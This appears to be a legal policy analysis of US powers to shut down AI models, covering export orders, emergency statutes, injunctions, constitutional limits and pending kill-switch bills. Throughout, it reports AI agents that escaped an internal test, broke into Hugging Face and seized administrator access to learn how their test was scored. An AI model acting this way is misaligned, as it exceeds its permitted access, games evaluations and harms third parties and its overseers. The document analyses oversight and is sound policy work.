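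### Would the same tool fit a loss of control?

If Lutnick had sent OpenAI a similar letter on 22 July, the day after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's American employees could have kept running the internal model behind most of the attack without a licence. Only their foreign colleagues would have had to stop.

The June order shut down two models worldwide because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. An employer can check the nationality of its own staff, so it would not need to switch off an internal model for everyone. Such an order might also slow the response to an incident. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 again until Commerce exempted them on 26 June.

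A letter about GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part in the attack, would have had a greater effect. If OpenAI could not separate American users from foreign ones either, all users would have lost access. But the agents had escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI could have continued that kind of test with American staff.

The legal basis would also be weaker, because officials would have to connect the incident to foreign military intelligence. AI agents that break into an American company to learn how a test is scored have no obvious connection to it. Officials could rely on section 4817 alone, but they would then need a better answer to the House members' question about procedure.

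Export law fits better if a model copies its own weights to a server abroad. Sending controlled technology out of the country is an ordinary export, and weights are the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology. A licence requirement might give developers a stronger reason to guard their weights, but it would not stop an agent that had already begun copying them.

In an essay published days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct power. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his view that the government should be able to block a model's deployment if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks in one of four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control. Officials could then act on the model's own behaviour, without having to find a foreign user. But this power would not have covered the main model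 in July either, unless "deployment" included internal use.

Export controls may be more useful as a threat. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to skip the voluntary route now know this. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. After a loss of control, officials could press a developer in the same way to shut down an internal model. If the developer refused, an export order would still leave its American employees free to run the model.

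## What other US powers exist today, and what limits would the courts set?

Officials who want to stop everyone from using a model, including the developer's American employees, need a power outside export control law. Congress has never passed a law for taking an AI model out of service. Officials would have to adapt laws on economic emergencies, foreign technology, military supply or consumer protection, or ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

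| Legal basis | What it permits | Speed | Main obstacle after a loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1702 | Blocking dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | Days | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Information technology supply chain rules, 15 C.F.R. part 791 | Banning technology from suppliers tied to a foreign adversary | Months | The leading US developers are not such suppliers |
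| Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. §§ 4501–4568 | Putting government orders first, allocating scarce goods, demanding information | Days to weeks | The Act is for securing supplies |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, 15 U.S.C. §§ 45 and 53(b) | Stopping unfair or deceptive practices | Days to weeks through a court, otherwise months or years | The harm must fall on consumers |
| State consumer protection and public nuisance law | An injunction at a state attorney general's request | Weeks or months | State courts have limited reach over training elsewhere |
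| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(g) | A hacking victim's suit for damages and an injunction | Hours to days for a temporary order | The victim must prove intentional access |

### Emergency powers and foreign suppliers

Under IEEPA, the president can block a wide range of dealings after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". When an American company's AI agents escape from the company's own test, as in July, the threat originates in the United States, even if some victims are abroad. The Act would fit better if a foreign state had stolen the model's weights.

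A foreign country or national must also have an interest in the property involved. Courts have read "interest" broadly, so contracts with foreign customers might be enough for a public model. An internal model has no customers, so officials would have to find some other foreign interest.

IEEPA also has an exception for informational materials, which prevents the president from using it to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of material such as publications, films and artworks in any medium. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that an essay a model writes for a customer abroad is also informational material. The argument is much weaker for an agent that logs into someone else's server, so an order that disabled only agents would be easier to defend.

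The supply chain rules are based on IEEPA and cover technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but allowed updates to continue until late September. The rules would suit an incident caused by a Chinese model, but Commerce can take 180 days or more to reach a final decision.

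### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies fill government orders first. President Biden invoked it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025 before anyone had challenged it in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing US limits on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that a generous reading of the act might allow officials to make cloud companies refuse customers the government hasn't vetted, which could cut off developers that rent their computing power.

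They consider the Act too risky a basis for restricting models, because Congress meant it to increase supplies. The Act also forbids hoarding scarce materials. That might cover advanced chips but not model weights, since anyone who has the weights can copy them. The Act's power to compel information looks more useful after an incident. Officials could try to use it to get the logs and the list of running models that they would need to justify a stop under another law.

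### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has restricted some AI products. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose these terms on an unwilling company.

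A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits don't outweigh the injury. The July attack injured Hugging Face, a company that was not using OpenAI's product when the agents broke in. The FTC would have to show that such attacks are likely to hurt consumers too. It might find deception easier to prove, for instance if a developer had advertised safeguards that it didn't have. But the usual remedy for a false claim is an order to stop making it, which could leave the model online.

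On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Engadget reports.

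An FTC investigation can uncover evidence, but it doesn't stop a model's deployment. On 1 October, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found violations or what enforcement might follow. To stop deployment quickly, the agency would have to ask a federal court for an injunction.

### Who could ask a court for an injunction?

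A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, in urgent cases without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended for another 14. It could be issued as fast as the June export order, and someone outside the executive branch would have looked at the evidence first. For a longer injunction, the plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

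The victim of a break-in has the most direct claim. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and sought an injunction, but it would have had to prove that OpenAI intended the access. OpenAI would reply that it meant the agents to stay in their sandbox. That defense gets weaker each time a company restarts agents it knows have escaped before.

A victim who sued would probably not get the whole model switched off. Courts try to make an injunction no broader than the plaintiff's injury requires, so a judge might only order the developer to keep its agents out of the victim's systems. Private plaintiffs usually also have to post security to cover the developer's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake. If a stop costs $50 million a day, as in the invented example earlier, the security could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

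The federal government doesn't have to post security, but outside the FTC Act it has no obvious claim. It could sue over intrusions into its own computers, but Keith reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's models read only public information on the US government sites they reached. The government might also rely on an 1895 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike because they were obstructing interstate commerce. That precedent could plausibly cover an AI agent that disabled a port or a payment network, but not the July attack.

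Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June after reviewing a suspected gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, so the case was originally about misuse and harm to consumers. On 28 September he filed a motion that also cites the Hugging Face attack. In it, he asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and to bar it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Adults could still use ChatGPT.

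The motion uses OpenAI's warnings as evidence, including Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans can control them. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that Florida claims it needs only a "clear legal right" to relief, which it could establish by showing that it is likely to win. But the consumer law that Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and a state judge may be unable to control training elsewhere. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned no ruling on the motion.

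The remedy doesn't fit the main claim very well. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT, a judge could order it to correct its advertising and add warnings. Florida also alleges a public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. Nuisance law suits agents that break into strangers' systems better, because it protects the public at large and lets judges order a defendant to end the danger.

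Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to young and vulnerable users. They want the court to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). A judge would struggle to enforce that condition because there is no agreed test for alignment. Texas filed its own suit on 23 October (Brewer, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, 2026).

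### Can state AI laws stop a model?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. None of the three laws gives an official the power to order a model offline. In 2025 the New York legislature passed a stronger version that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban.

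Illinois also requires independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first among the states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Victims can't sue under it, according to BillTrack50. New York's maximum fines are the same, and California's is $1 million per violation.

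These fines are small for the companies involved. At $50 million a day, the stop in the earlier example would cost $3 million in about an hour and a half.

SB 53 could still put some pressure on a developer to halt. It allows California to fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, so a company that promised in its framework to pause after an escape would be liable if it carried on. But the company writes the framework and can amend it. California's attorney general might also use the state's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. A court could then order the developer to file a missing report, though it would have little reason to order the model switched off.

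The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard for developers. If so, it is a standard for disclosure, and a state that wants to stop a model must rely on older laws, as Florida has done.

### The June executive order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release. The Next Web reports that participation is voluntary and that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Fortune reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aim of working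 "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect information systems.

The order doesn't require a developer to submit a model, wait for the result or withdraw a model that does badly. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a statute or a constitutional power to bind private companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies promise four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's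 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

That wording addresses loss of control more directly than the June order against Anthropic did. But the companies promise only to fix any problems they find, not to suspend a model in the meantime. Business Standard points out that the accord sets up no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord "morally" binding. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

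The FTC could give the accord some legal force, because it can treat a broken public promise as deception. If a company advertised outside audits but never commissioned one, the FTC could sue. The likely result would be an order to keep the promise or stop making it.

### Would a shutdown violate free speech?

Suppose agents running on a company's hosted model break into a hospital group's servers. The next day, the Commerce Department orders the developer to stop running the model for 30 days, for both customers and staff, except in isolated tests. The halt costs the developer and its customers $1.5 billion. The developer keeps the weights, and the order doesn't mention what the model writes.

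The developer would probably argue that the order is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it takes place. Mark and Scher distinguish between a classic prior restraint, which forbids particular speech outright, and an administrative one, such as a licensing system. US courts almost always strike down the classic kind. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing secret military documents and lost. The standard was "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

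A licensing system can survive a court challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and requires the government to justify any refusal. A restriction that doesn't depend on what anyone says may not need even these safeguards.

Whether any of this applies depends on which part of a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably treat the parts differently:

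- **Weights** are probably not protected, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas.
- **Training and inference algorithms** probably are, because engineers write, read and discuss them, much as they would any other text.
- **Outputs** are probably protected as the speech of the person who uses the model. The model itself has no speech rights.

These are predictions, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on any of the three. Their main authority on software, a 1990s case about an encryption program, isn't binding. The question of outputs is also disputed in a private suit over the Florida shooting, in which a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

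The 30-day order leaves the weights with the developer and lets its engineers publish their algorithms. Its effect on outputs is harder to defend, because a novelist who drafts with the model can't use it for a month. The government's best answer is that it is responding to a break-in, regardless of what the novelist wanted to write. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because prostitution was taking place there, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. In 2025 it upheld a law that threatened to close TikTok in the United States, even assuming that the law affected speech.

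Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral restrictions on speech. The government must show that the restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A federal appeals court applied this test in October 2026 when it allowed Florida to ban social media accounts for children under 14, according to CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*. The AI order would probably pass too, because the novelist can use other models and the ban ends after a month. It could well fail if the developer showed that disconnecting the agents would have worked just as well.

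An order after misuse would face a harder test. If officials shut down a model because it tells people how to make a weapon, they are objecting to the content of its answers. They would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this test for biological weapons, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching legal skills to terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack.

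Mark and Scher were less confident about loss of control, which they thought some courts might find too abstract. But they wrote in September 2025, and a judge could now read reports of actual break-ins. Those reports support a short suspension better than a permanent ban, since none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. Mark and Scher also warn that an outright ban on development would be close to a classic prior restraint, which could be a problem for Florida's motion.

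### Does the developer get a hearing first?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Emergencies are an exception. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately close a surface mine that endangered the public. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and was entitled to an answer within five days.

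The 30-day order could follow the same pattern, with a hearing in the first week. Without that hearing, the order would be much harder to defend in court, because the developer would have lost most of the month before anyone heard its side. The three-day suspension suggested earlier for AI incidents, with a hearing before any renewal, would be easier still to defend.

Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of a licensing system negligible. But they were assessing approval before release, whereas an emergency order takes away a service the company already sells. In *The Off Switch* (2026), the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka expected a due process challenge to the June export order because Anthropic had no chance to fix the flaw and received no formal findings to contest. The firm was wrong to say there was no written order, but Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the objection is still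 a good one.

### Would the government have to pay?

The government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. If officials seized the developer's chips or weights, the developer would have a strong claim. The 30-day order lets the developer keep both and restricts only their use. For such restrictions, courts usually consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

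The developer would probably lose a claim for compensation. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work, and the Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing. In 2002, the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. A one-month ban on one model would be much shorter, and the model would have caused the incident, whereas the mine owners had done nothing wrong.

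Even a successful claim would not end the shutdown, because the usual remedy is compensation afterwards. But the prospect of a $1.5 billion claim might make officials hesitate, and a law specifying in advance who bears the cost would reduce that pressure.

### Did Congress authorise the order?

The order would most likely fail on this question. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

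Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI, given that private investment in the technology passed $100 billion in 2024. Arguing that it is suspending only one model for one month may not help the government, because courts look at the power an agency claims as well as how it has used it. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a two-month ban on evictions, which had little more than five weeks left, because Congress had not clearly authorised it.

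None of the federal laws in the table clearly authorises Commerce to switch off an American model for American users. The courts have also become stricter about IEEPA, the broadest of these laws. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. An injunction doesn't require Commerce to have this authority, because a judge makes the decision, but the plaintiff still needs a valid legal claim.

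### Was the order arbitrary?

Courts can also overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, they can do so if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

To pass this review, Commerce would have to explain why it stopped the whole model and not just the agents, and why it chose 30 days. If the developer had other models with the same fault, Commerce would also have to explain why it left them online. Officials may not know all of this the day after a break-in. They could say so in the order and set a date to review it, which would be easier to defend than a confident explanation that the logs later disprove.

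General rules for suspending models would take much longer to make than a single order. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a final review, a total of up to eight months. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause". A federal appeals court accepted that justification for rules on revoking pilots' licences on security grounds, although the government issued them in 2003, more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI agency would do better to write its rules before an incident, when it has time for public comment.

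Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual court review for arbitrariness. Officials who use an export letter therefore have less to justify to a judge, which gives them a reason to use one even when it fits the incident badly.

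## What would the bills before Congress add?

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give officials clear authority to stop a model, which existing law does not. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act after an incident. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Department act when it expects a catastrophe. Neither bill had become law by late November, and both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before 3 January 2027.

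### The Kill Switch Act, from report to shutdown

The sponsor's draft of 13 July sets out the procedure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline and fines for the bill as introduced. It doesn't describe the appeal, so the appeal provisions could have changed since the draft.

Companies would have to prepare before anything went wrong. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would issue a rule requiring them to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as throttling, and ways to move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. A working backup makes stopping a system less disruptive,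 and so makes it easier to justify stopping early.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, quotes a supporter who points out that no law guarantees the largest developers can shut down their systems. The concern seems real, since OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last version of the models behind the attack. The draft doesn't mention a list of running versions or a regular test of the shutdown switch, so the agency would have to write both into its rule.

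A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to act, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. The department would have to verify compliance, for instance through an audit or an on-site inspection. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restore the model if the order was a mistake.

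Suppose the Secretary orders a company at noon on 1 March to stop a model. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer by then counts as a refusal. The company also has until 30 April to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

Because silence counts as a refusal, the company would have an answer by 8 March at the latest, but a refusal by silence would come without an explanation. The draft doesn't require the order itself to give reasons either, although the Secretary must send Congress a report on the determination behind it. Like Anthropic in June, the company could have an order to contest without any findings to respond to.

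The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine is about 15 times its daily revenue. A much larger company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. In the earlier invented example, a stop costs $50 million a day, and a developer that bore most of that would save money by leaving the model on. The draft also lets the Attorney General sue, which is probably the stronger threat, because a judge can jail people who defy a court order.

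Under one exception, a company does not break the law if it corrects a minor violation or "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but the exception needs to be fixed because it might also let a company leave a forgotten copy of a runaway model running for a month after finding it.

### When could officials act, and when would the order end?

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". An order could still come before any harm, because several kinds of covered incident, such as concealment from a monitor, require none. But the Secretary could not issue one for a model that had only shown in tests that it could attack a power company, or for a rival's model with the same flaw as one already involved in an incident.

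The draft mentions "a credible risk of a covered incident" only in the passage on milder steps the agency must consider for its rule. A company might therefore have to throttle its own model because of a risk, while the Secretary could order it to do so only after an incident.

The draft sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. If the company in the example repairs its model by 15 May, it will have missed the deadline for reconsideration by ten weeks and the deadline for going to the D.C. Circuit by two weeks. The Secretary could still lift the order, but the draft doesn't require anyone to examine the repair, so a developer has little reason to pay for repairs.

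### Would the Kill Switch Act apply to an unreleased model?

The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and meets the $100 million computing test and the $500 million revenue test. If a single model has to meet every condition, the bill leaves out internal models and many new ones. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill this way and doubts that it would cover the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

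The text before the U.S. Congress also allows a broader reading. Its definition of "covered technology" contains only the cost test, and a covered entity must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". OpenAI could qualify as a covered entity because of the models it sells, and an order could then extend to any model that cost it enough to develop, whether or not it had been released. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a developer facing a $20 million daily fine would argue for the narrower one.

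Neither reading covers a company that keeps its best model for internal use and sells nothing. The department must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so it could try to include such companies. It would be safer for Congress to name internal deployment in the Act, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### What the FRONTIER Act does differently

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The power would apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. An order would automatically cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. In July, such an order would probably have covered the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July, but not the different internal model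 whose agents regained administrator access on 19 July, unless Commerce had named that model too.

An order must be based on an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A court might still give the word its ordinary meaning, so Commerce would be wise to explain why it must act now.

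Commerce could start with a provisional order after a preliminary determination. It would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if there was no time. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, Commerce would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. It could renew that order for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal would require a new finding.

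Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and Commerce would have 14 days to decide. These requirements are much better than the Kill Switch Act's open-ended order. They also address most of Maldonado's complaint that the June order produced no published standard, although Commerce would have to publish only its final orders.

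The main weakness is that a developer might wait up to 40 days for an independent decision. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce must show "adequate evidence" to a hearing officer, but it may appoint that officer. In the mine closures that the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, owners could get a decision within five days.

Courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, no judge would decide whether Commerce had followed the statute. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and under this bill an order that short could end without ordinary review.

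Commerce would hear about problems sooner than Homeland Security would. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which under this bill includes loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. They would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if lives were at risk. Members of the public, including victims such as RubyGems, could also report incidents. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protections, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had found them in an earlier draft.

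The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an outside verifier with a government licence. The verifier would report at least every six months, examine internal use as well as public products, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours. This would partly solve the problem that only the developer has the evidence.

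Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum under the Kill Switch Act, but wilful violations could also lead to up to ten years in prison. Executives who might treat a fine as a business expense would probably take the risk of prison more seriously.

### The July attack and the June order under these bills

Neither House bill clearly covers the Hugging Face attack. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would not have to predict harm, but OpenAI could invoke the testing exception and the narrow reading of "such technology". Neither defence would help OpenAI under the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would have to show a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. Commerce could cite the agents' administrator rights at a company that supplies AI models to many others, though its case would be weaker because the agents appear to have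 pursued little more than their test scores.

Congress could combine the two approaches by letting officials impose a short suspension after a serious break-in and requiring a forecast of catastrophic harm only for a longer one. It would also have to say how the two powers fit together, because the FRONTIER Act would be the exclusive means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could argue that its order responded to a past incident rather than a future risk, but a developer would point out that officials rarely shut down a model unless they think it is still dangerous.

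The exclusivity clause could also prevent another order like the one against Anthropic, which was based on fears of misuse. Officials who feared a catastrophe would have to use the FRONTIER Act's procedure, which requires written reasons and conditions for lifting the order. They might avoid this by citing a different ground, such as foreign military intelligence.

Anthropic's main defence might not succeed under this bill. The bill excludes information that is already public, but only if a similar version is available "from a source other than a foundation model", so showing that a rival's model gives the same answer would not be enough. Anthropic could still argue that the bill covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available".

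### Blocking models before release

Three other proposals would not depend on an incident. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

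A power to block releases would not by itself stop a company from running a model internally. It also would not cover a model already on the market, unless the final text lets officials withdraw it. The duty of care may matter more for loss-of-control incidents, because it could apply to how a company tests and contains its agents.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme before release, but would not require them to pass the tests. A developer that refused to take part, or to provide information the department requested, would also face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The sanction would therefore help the government find out about dangers, but would not give it a new way to stop them.

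The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would go furthest. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that it would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

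The law firm lists three of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the ban would cover the models that broke into Hugging Face and probably every leading model that helps engineers write AI code. If a system has to meet all of them, the ban might cover nothing that exists today.

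| Proposal | Who decides | Ground | Measures | Appeal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | A covered incident has occurred | Stop inference, cut access, suspend accounts, shut down | Petition within 48 hours, D.C. Circuit within 60 days | No general override |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal district court after a final order | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
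| Senate draft | Federal government, with the testing body undecided in September | Model judged unsafe | Block release | Federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department runs the tests | Developer fails to take part | Ban on deployment, daily fines | No special procedure | No general override |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new department | Model meets the definition of superintelligence | Ban release, pause advanced development | Unclear | Unclear |

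Two more bills would help victims sue. Crowell & Moring reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Depending on the wording, a new right to sue could spare a victim such as Hugging Face from proving that the developer intended the access.

### Should federal law override the states?

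The dispute over state AI laws could delay these bills. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and issued an executive order on a national framework a month later (Jung, 2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that overriding state laws (preemption) will require a compromise between the parties.

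In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year override of state laws in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The override had already drawn significant opposition to Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

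Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A federal ceiling stops states from adding stricter rules, which a federal floor would allow. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its override of state rules made it harmful overall.

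The FRONTIER Act would override state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. This override is narrower than the June version, but it has no end date. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it targets. The text forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. If the sponsors want to displace existing laws, they should say so in the bill.

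The bill would override state duties before the federal duties that replace them take effect. It sets no later date for the override, but it gives Commerce 180 days to set up a reporting channel and large developers at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. For up to six months, a developer might not have to report an incident to anyone. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system works.

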